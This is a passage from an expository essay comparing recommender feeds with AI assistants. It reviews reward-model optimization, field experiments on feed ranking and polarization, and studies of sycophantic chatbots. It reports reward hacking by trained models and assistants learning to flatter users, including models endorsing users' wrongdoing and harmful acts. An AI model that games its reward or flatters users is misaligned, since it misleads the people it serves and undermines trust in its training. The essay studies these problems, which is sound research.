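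Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a large reward model in place of human raters and smaller reward models trained on its choices. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that optimizing a language model against a reward closely resembles choosing among random draws with noisy information about which is best. If so, training an assistant is more like ranking a huge catalogue of possible replies than its open-ended output suggests.

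An imperfect reward model lowers the real gain further. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with users' judgements, and both follow normal distributions. A reply that scores 4.9 with the reward model will score only about 2.4 with users on average. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a worse pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the replies levels off and then falls. This can happen even when a developer only picks the best of N replies, without further training.

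An assistant trained with a poor reward model may learn to exploit the model's errors and write strange replies that please nobody. Those replies are failures, but they don't influence users. A more accurate reward model also predicts how people react to flattery, so the same optimization can teach the assistant to exploit users' weaknesses instead.

### Catalogues, creators and weights

The catalogue behind a feed also changes, because creators do part of the optimizing. Someone who tries four thumbnails for a video and keeps the one that gets the most clicks is doing best-of-4 sampling by hand. Other creators then copy that thumbnail and vary it. Over time the catalogue fills with items that score better, even if the platform never retrains its ranking model. This is much slower than training a model because people have to make each item. They also usually make it for an audience rather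 than for one person.

Boutilier and colleagues imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could get any creator to make anything it proposed. No real platform has that power, because creators have their own skills, interests and costs. The developer of an assistant comes much closer to having it, because its own model writes every response.

A platform that can't direct creators may also drive them away by accident. Boutilier and colleagues describe eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and either creator will quit if fewer than four people visit in a given period. A feed that sends everyone to their favourite loses the second creator and can then recommend only the first, even to the three users who preferred the second. It could have kept both by sending the second creator a user who only slightly prefers the first.

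Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, had a different supply problem. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a significant share of the platform's creators are content farms that repackage and clip other videos. Kuaishou's new recommender, OneRec, gave these videos much more exposure when engineers left out the usual filters. The engineers then lowered the reward for such videos whenever their share of recommendations passed a set level, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% and left watch time stable. This fix was possible because the company could identify the videos it wanted to show less often.

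When the developer's own model writes the content, optimization changes the model's weights, the numbers used to compute everything it writes, whether relationship advice, code reviews or answers about medicine. If optimization rewards agreeing with people in one of these areas, the tendency may spread to the others. A platform can delete a video, but the developer has to retrain the model, change its instructions or return to an earlier version to correct a tendency.

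Averages can also hide how a rare behaviour spreads. Suppose one reply in a million uses a trick that always beats the alternatives. With exact best-of-4 training, the trick appears in about 0.1% of replies after five rounds and in 65% after ten. A feed can spread a winning post faster, because it can show the post to everyone as soon as it finds it. But unlike the post, which remains a single item, a trick in the model's weights can appear in conversations about anything.

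One advantage of concentrating control in one company is that a successful correction to the weights reaches every user of the new version, with no creators to persuade. A developer removes the incentive for sensational replies when it stops rewarding them, whereas a platform that removes a sensational video leaves its maker with the same reasons to upload another.

Outsiders have trouble checking either system. They can watch a popular video, but they can't easily see who was shown it or why. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely permit research that might make them look bad. An assistant's reply usually has only one reader outside the company, so the developer may be the only one who can see a pattern across thousands of conversations.

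### What is easier to control when the system writes

There is a good case that writing makes a system safer, because a developer can tell an assistant in plain words not to flatter users or press them to stay, and then train it to comply. A ranking model that estimates the probability of a like can't follow such an instruction, so its engineers have to translate the rule into something they can calculate. Kuaishou's engineers did this when they identified the content farms' videos and reduced the reward for them.

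Users can also ask an assistant why it recommended something, request the opposing argument or tell it to drop the subject. Boutilier and colleagues expect conversation to improve recommenders because a user can ask for a cheaper restaurant or more upbeat music instead of waiting for the system to work out these preferences from clicks.

A rater, a researcher or a second model can also read an assistant's reply and notice that it flatters the user. But someone who reads every post in a recommender's feed may find nothing wrong, because the influence comes from the selection of posts. Carroll and colleagues treat the user's lack of awareness as one mark of manipulation, and suggest that many recommenders may already meet that condition because so few people understand how they work.

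A system's written explanation of its choice may not be accurate. In *PushDualGen*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Kuaishou to choose push notifications. They argue that newer, generative recommenders are black boxes whose choices are hard to trace, so their model writes a short text to explain each item. But it picks the item first and writes the text afterwards, so the text may describe a choice that it did not influence. An assistant's account of its own motives has a similar weakness, because the account is itself a product of the training that shaped the assistant's behavior.

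A reply can also sway the person rating it, so a rater may notice a clumsy compliment but miss a skilful one. Selecting replies by such ratings would remove only the clumsy compliments.

Written rules help most when the reward signal enforces them. Suppose a rule makes the rare trick in the example a thousand times less common at the start but doesn't affect which replies win. This delays the trick's spread by only about five rounds, because 4⁵ is roughly a thousand. If the reward model also penalizes the trick enough that it loses, further rounds of training make it rarer still. An assistant's developer is better placed than a feed's engineers to write such a rule and check replies against it, but must be willing to accept the lower ratings that may follow.

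### Systems that both rank and write

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a recommender that borrows the methods of a language model. A single model replaces the usual stages of finding and ranking candidates and generates a list of videos in one go. It raised watch time on Kuaishou by 1.6%.

OneRec generates codes for existing videos rather than the videos themselves. Each video has a three-part code called a semantic ID. To build one, the system turns the video's images, speech and captions, together with data on which videos people watch, into lists of numbers. It finds the nearest of 8,192 reference points, subtracts that point, and repeats the process twice on what is left over. The three reference points make up the code, from coarse to fine. OneRec writes a code one part at a time, as a language model writes words, and then looks up the matching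 video. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, reports that Google and Meta also use semantic IDs in their ranking systems.

Three parts with 8,192 options each allow about 550 billion codes, far more than the number of videos on Kuaishou. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated matched no video. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%. OneRec has nothing to show the user when a code is invalid, whereas an assistant that produces strange output still gives the user text to read.

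OneRec can therefore affect a viewer only in the ways a ranker can, but it is trained much like an assistant, with a reward model scoring the candidates it generates. Its training also has the same problems. When the engineers trained the model on candidates from its latest version instead of the pretrained one, the predicted viewing rate rose by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking.

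For the next version, the company trained directly on how long people watched. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid reward hacking. It removes the reward model's errors, but it also trains the recommender more directly to find whatever keeps people watching. In a small test where the new system handled every request, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on Kuaishou's main app and 37% on its lighter one. If that continued at full scale, new creators would have less reason to upload, and the catalogue might narrow.

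Feeds of AI-made video can loosen the limit set by the catalogue. Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was "not far-fetched" to imagine a recommender generating content itself. If users make the clips with an AI tool and the platform only ranks them, people are still the creators and just work faster. By the earlier formula, even a thousand times as many clips would raise the best score only modestly. But if the platform also trains the video generator on watch time, the optimization changes the generator's weights, as has already happened with some generated advertisements. Such a feed would combine an assistant's ability to make new things with the implicit feedback that recommenders use. It would have neither the protection of a fixed catalogue nor the deliberate judgements of raters.

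Assistants also do a lot of ranking. An assistant that searches for a camera chooses among products that other people made, and ChatGPT also selects advertisements. Sellers and publishers therefore have a reason to write pages that assistants will pick, just as creators make videos that feeds will promote. The available products limit what the assistant can recommend, but it writes the description itself and can fit it to everything the user has said about their budget and plans. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a camera, whose value to the buyer depends on how well it serves them over time. A recommender may never observe that, and the purchase is much easier to record. An assistant trained on purchases could therefore be rewarded as much for a persuasive description as for recommending a suitable camera.

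## Field experiments on whether recommenders change or harm their users

The argument from recommenders to assistants treats as established that feeds raised engagement by changing their users. This combines three claims: that ranking raises engagement, that ranking changes or harms users, and Russell's claim that ranking systems learned to change users because doing so raised their scores.

Each claim could be true without the next. A feed of cat videos might keep people watching for hours without changing any of their opinions. A feed in random order might change opinions if the posts were persuasive, even though random ordering involves no learning. Only the claim about learning makes feeds a precedent for learned influence in assistants, and it is the hardest to test from outside a company.

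### Ranking and engagement

To measure the effects of ranking, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feed. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that users moved to the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. The participants were US adults who had accepted a survey invitation at the top of their feeds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

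People with chronological feeds spent some of the lost time on other companies' recommenders. Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The experiment therefore compared people who had lost one ranked feed with people who had kept it, and both groups still used recommenders.

X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could run a similar experiment there without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user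 to about the 56th percentile. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

In a third experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people in the US a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some participants kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives that promoted material such as constructive comments or reliable news. With the alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, as one would expect if the platforms had tuned their rankings to hold people's attention. On X, however, it rose by 0.32 minutes a day.

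The extra time users spent after the researchers changed X's ranking suggests that the original ranking wasn't maximizing time. X's score counts predicted actions such as likes and replies, so the company may not have been trying to maximize time. The extension also covered only desktop browsers, and some of the extra time could have moved there from people's phones. Ranking raises engagement, as LinkedIn's A/B tests also found, but a ranked feed can still be far from the most engaging feed possible.

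### Attitudes after Facebook and Instagram users lost their ranked feeds

On both platforms, people whose ranked feeds were replaced with chronological ones saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. The share of content from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. More of the feed came from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

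Guess and colleagues found no significant change in users' political knowledge, voter turnout, polarization over policy issues, or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. In the other experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts. This reduced the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but had no detectable effect on polarization.

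Meta took the results as support for its claim that its platforms do not polarize people. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that Talia Jomini Stroud, who co-led the outside academics, disagreed that the papers supported everything the company had said. Her disagreement was justified, because changing a feed for three months is a weak test of what years of ranking may have done.

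One weakness is that the researchers changed individual feeds and left the rest of the platform alone. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked ones. Creators still wrote for an audience that mostly used ranked feeds, so their incentives stayed the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli et al., 2025) makes this criticism and also reports a different result for Twitter (now X). Users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading chronological ones. But these were reactions to single posts, and the feelings may fade within minutes.

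Tom Cunningham, who worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect of Meta's experiments on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*. Affective polarization in the US grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, because they changed only part of one person's exposure for a short time. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, more than half of the national increase.

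Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries haven't seen a similar rise. He bases his view on this history rather than on the experiments, which he thinks were too small to settle the question.

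These experiments also left some of Facebook's recommenders unchanged. In the essay *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, former Facebook researcher Solomon Messing points out that Facebook also suggests friends, pages and groups. Those suggestions determine which posts the feed can rank. Someone who had joined a group at Facebook's suggestion would still see its posts after being switched to a chronological feed.

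### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the 2020 election to limit the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. The original paper on the experiment didn't report these measures. The ranked feed in the experiment was therefore temporarily calmer than Facebook's usual one.

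Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to see what difference this made. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the measures could explain a little under half of that gap. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. If the measures had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8 without them, still 22% below the chronological feed's.

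This probably overstates the correction, because the drop overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two studies also measured untrustworthiness differently, one by ratings of news outlets and the other by how often a source had been reported. But some feed changes came before the election, on October 9, 12, 20 and 21, according to a timeline in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

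Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had moved people to another alternative to Facebook's ranking. The objection is instead about the feed they compared that alternative with. The editors of *Science*, which had published the experiment, thought the objection serious enough to run an editorial about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

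The null result on attitudes still holds, but only for Facebook's feed with emergency measures in place, which over three months left people about as polarized as a chronological feed did. Facebook's ordinary feed might have polarized them more. Outsiders can't easily check, because the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

### Attitudes after X users switched ranking on

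Meta's experiment took a ranked feed away from people who were used to it. If ranking changes people in lasting ways, removing it may not change them back. X was a better place to test this because 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so Gauthier and colleagues could switch ranking on for some people and off for others.

Switching it on moved political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. That would move a typical person to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The raw averages show the asymmetry:

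| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
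| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed looked much like those who had been using it all along. This comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feed themselves and the two groups differed from the start. For example, those on the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree. The comparison between people who switched feeds and those who stayed is stronger, because they were randomly assigned to switch or stay.

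A small sample does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off the ranked feed. About 3,800 participants had started on that feed, three times as many as had started on the chronological one. That was enough to detect a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations, but the measured change was 0.02, in the conservative direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed would also show posts from those accounts, so switching back wouldn't remove them. Participants who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed would have seen 60% more posts by conservative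 accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

That would also explain why Meta's experiment found nothing. Facebook's users may already have followed the pages and joined the groups that ranking had led them to. But the asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen a chronological feed respond to ranking differently from everyone else. Reweighting the sample by age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, though it can't adjust for personality.

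The X experiment is the best evidence that a real company's ranking changes people's opinions, but it is weaker evidence for Russell's account of how they change. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change. Democrats' views hardly changed, and the shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. A feed that makes people more predictable by making them extreme should have affected both sides, unless one side was already as predictable as it could get.

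The conservative tilt may also have had nothing to do with learning. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, well before he bought the company.

### Reordering feeds to change attitudes

Other researchers have written their own ranking rules to test whether the order of posts can affect attitudes. In a ten-day experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in 1,256 volunteers' X feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence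 political polarisation* put the difference at about two degrees on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", which he compared to roughly three years of natural change.

Stray and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect over a longer period. Across all five alternative rankings, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and an overall index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable sources.

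An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, and the researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, so one modest result could easily be a fluke. Piccardi's experiment found an effect in the same direction, which makes this one more believable. The extension couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect.

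These experiments show that ranking can shift how people feel about their opponents, as Russell's account requires, but not that the platforms' own systems were exploiting this effect. The researchers chose which posts to promote because they expected those posts to affect attitudes, so no ranking model had to learn which posts would do so.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Critics of YouTube often describe a rabbit hole, in which recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of the recommendations from what viewers would have watched anyway.

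*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that watch videos as a person might. Partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their politics. The recommended videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme as an account followed more recommendations, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. This increase was largest for right-leaning accounts.

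An audit of this kind can't show whether the algorithm makes what a viewer watches worse than it would otherwise be. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added the missing comparison. It used the viewing histories of 125 real users, with many more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would contain. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

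The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, on average, than the users had chosen for themselves. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It stayed roughly constant over the 60 videos, but would have changed if recommendations had become steadily more extreme. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from their sidebars within about 30 videos, but stayed on the homepage longer.

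However, a bot has no opinions for YouTube to change, and the users whose histories the bots copied had also been receiving recommendations. This method would therefore count any effect of those recommendations on users' tastes as the users' own preference. If YouTube had turned someone into a devoted viewer of far-right channels, the results would look the same as if that person had arrived with those tastes. In both cases, the user's viewing would be more extreme than the recommendations. The histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, after YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommendations, so they can't be used to assess the earlier system.

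In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead of bots. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people chose what to watch next from four recommendations. A slanted system offered three videos that matched the politics of the video they had just watched and one that didn't, while a balanced system offered two of each. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

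The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their attitudes. The choice of the first video did influence moderates, so the videos could persuade some people. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

On YouTube's short-video feed, engagement may lead away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes an audit that started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Recommendations lost most of their connection to these topics after the first step and drifted towards entertainment and other non-political videos. Longer viewing made the drift more sustained. X's ranked feed also contained 21.5% more posts from entertainment accounts than its chronological one. Politically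 extreme users may be easy to predict, as Russell says, but a feed can also get reliable clicks with entertainment.

### Wellbeing and compulsive use

A feed that doesn't change people's political views might still make them unhappy or keep them scrolling for longer than they want. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports evidence from a field experiment that Facebook as a whole has both effects. People who leave Facebook give up friends' news, arguments, advertisements and comparisons with other people as well as the ranking, so this doesn't show that the ranking algorithm lowers wellbeing.

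Experiments on ranking alone have not found the same effect. Neither switch on X significantly changed people's wellbeing over seven weeks. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from any of their changes, although people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. But the alternatives they tested were still ranked feeds, and might share whatever makes ranked feeds bad for people.

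The boldest claims are about young people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media are largely responsible for a mental health crisis among young people, and he favours minimum ages of 14 for smartphones and 16 for social media. Thorp (2024) discusses the book in *Unsettled science on social media*, an editorial in *Science*, and, as the title indicates, considers the question open. The participants in the Facebook, Instagram and X experiments were adults, so the null results can't refute a claim about teenagers.

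Critics disagree about how much weight such experiments deserve. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that surveys and other observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers usually trust the trials more, but trials also rely on assumptions, which can easily fail when studying social media's effect on a whole society. If everyone in a school moves their social life to Instagram, a pupil who deletes the app may feel lonelier, even if all of them would have been happier if nobody had used it.

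Compulsive use is even harder to identify from these studies. People used Facebook less when its feed was no longer ranked, but that could be because the feed was less compulsive or because it was less enjoyable. Time spent on Facebook can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would need to ask users whether they endorse what the ranked feed showed them.

### Did any ranking system learn to change people?

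These experiments compared the effects of finished systems and did not examine how the systems learned. To test Russell's explanation, a company could train two rankers on the same data, one rewarded for the user's next response and the other for engagement over several months, and then assign users to them at random. If he is right, the long-horizon ranker would pass over some posts that people were likely to click, its users' tastes would shift more than the other group's, and their later clicks would become easier to predict. For the explanation to hold, the shift and the rise in predictability would both have to appear before the extra engagement.

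Gauthier's experiment came closest, since it found both higher engagement and changed opinions. But it didn't show that the people whose opinions changed were the ones who became more engaged, or that their changed opinions contributed to the higher engagement. Entertainment and popular posts could have raised engagement while activists' posts changed opinions. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the system could have raised engagement by showing people what others already liked.

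Other findings fit simple prediction better than a strategy of changing people. YouTube's sidebar adapted to a switch to moderate videos within about 30 videos. A system that benefited from far-right tastes would be expected to keep recommending far-right videos to restore those tastes. And if X's ranker had learned to change its users to maximize engagement, it is surprising that outsiders could increase active time with more constructive posts. These findings are only hints, because a long-horizon system might respond to the switch in the same way, or might optimize for user actions other than time spent.

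Harmful content can also rise in a feed without any such strategy. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* draws on studies from inside and outside Facebook to argue that optimizing for reshares leads to more divisive content. Even a ranker that optimizes only for immediate responses would have this effect if angry posts attract reshares right away.

People at the company also make choices that affect what users see. Facebook showed in 2020 that it could reduce the reach of untrustworthy news with emergency measures, then withdrew them. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some employees that Facebook withdrew the measures to promote market growth. If those employees are right, the change came from the company's pursuit of growth rather than from anything the ranking model learned.

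Russell's empirical claim is therefore mostly unproven, and parts of it look wrong. Ranked feeds raise engagement, and X's feed changed some people's political opinions. But in the study with the best evidence of changed opinions, partisanship and hostility to the other party did not increase, and no experiment has shown that a feed made people more predictable. His explanation that algorithms changed people because doing so increased clicks remains a hypothesis. The experiments also provide no evidence of effects as large as the resurgence of fascism or the end of NATO.

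Claims of harm can also go too far. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, lists three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for this, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. Even if all three are misperceptions, X's ranking could still have moved its users' opinions, as the later experiment found.

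### What the record of harm implies

Recommenders can optimize successfully even when there is little evidence that they cause harm. Meta's ranked feeds raised engagement, keeping people on Facebook and Instagram for substantially longer, even though the experiment detected no change in political attitudes. A system can raise its score very successfully by harmless means, or by harmful ones that nobody measured.

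The null results are also weak evidence against learned influence in particular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Facebook's ranking had learned to polarize its users. If it had, an experiment that removed the ranking for three months might find no effect 80% of the time, because the changes persist. If it hadn't, the experiment would find no effect 95% of the time. A null result would then lower the probability only from 50% to about 46% (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95)). A study that switched ranking on for people who had never had it would be more informative, but such people are rare on most platforms.

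Proof that a recommender seriously harmed its users wouldn't show that it had learned to influence them. When Facebook users moved to a chronological feed, they saw over two-thirds more untrustworthy content, even though sorting by time involves no learning. Persuasive posts can change people under any system that shows them, and a company can promote such posts deliberately. To establish learned influence, a researcher would have to show that the system favoured those posts because of their effect on users, and that it stopped favouring them once it was no longer rewarded for doing so.

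Feeds are therefore a narrower precedent for assistants than Russell suggests. They show that companies can raise engagement by optimizing for it, and X's feed shows that people's opinions can shift in the process. Neither result shows that a system will discover how to change its users and do so to raise its score. Evidence that feeds don't do this wouldn't show that assistants won't. A ranker may have failed to learn such tactics only because its horizon was too short or its catalogue contained nothing suitable, and an assistant need not have either limit.

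## User studies of whether people reward the answers that serve them

Feeds learn from clicks and viewing time, which can record impulses that users regret a minute later. If those impulses are what spoiled feeds, assistants should be safer because they learn more from deliberate judgements. This assumes that people can tell, when they rate an answer, whether it serves them.

### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

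Milli and colleagues measured how far engagement on Twitter departs from people's considered wishes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the US. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

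Overall, users rated tweets ranked by engagement slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, and found them 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want from a feed in general, but a poor one for politics, where people react to posts they would rather not see.

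To simulate a feed that runs on explicit feedback, the researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's selection, this one was less angry and left readers happier. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two selections.

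So readers' deliberate judgements corrected for impulse, but they also favoured tweets the readers agreed with. The pool of tweets was small, and half had been selected for engagement, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. But the researchers based that rule on their own idea of a good feed rather than on readers' ratings.

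Users can also try to correct a feed by clicking strategically. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. If a tempting item holds her for 10 minutes and a more valuable one for 4, a feed that maximizes time will keep offering the tempting item unless she refuses it more than 60% of the time, because at 60% it also averages 4 minutes (0.4 × 10). Each time she refuses, she gives up a small pleasure, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A button that registers disinterest with an extra click makes the strategy much easier.

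Shirali applies the model to chatbots too. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if that delays their progress. The extra click helps only users who know, when they deliberate, which reply is better for them, and experiments on advice suggest that people often don't.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that explicitly took a side.

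On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models averaged about 87%, or 48 points more. The paper's headline figure, "49% more often", is in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely". The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39%, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would put the average model at 58%, well below the 77% of the least flattering one.

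The endorsement rate also counts only replies that took a side. A typical model did so in about 885 of its 3,027 replies, so roughly a quarter of all its replies openly endorsed the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint of the same title that the pattern held when they also counted implicit approval. The human answers came from professional advice columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit replies, who may be blunter than a friend would be.

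Harder cases gave similar results. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included pasting a supervisor's signature onto documents.

Newer models may do better. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) cites an August 2026 study of 17 models that measured how often a model reversed its position after the user stated a preference. The rate ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models reversed less often.

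Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US to find out how flattering advice affects people. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. The table gives the effect of flattery in points on seven-point scales.

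| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
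| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. After unflattering advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. The preference was modest, at half a point out of seven, but even a modest preference can shape a model optimized for ratings if it is consistent. If raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time, the reward-model formula given earlier scores it 0.2 points higher than the other reply, and training will push every similar reply toward flattery.

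Everyone in the experiments received either endorsement or disapproval, with no neutral condition, so endorsement may have raised people's certainty, disapproval may have lowered it, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics that did include a control, a chatbot that talked about owning dogs and cats.

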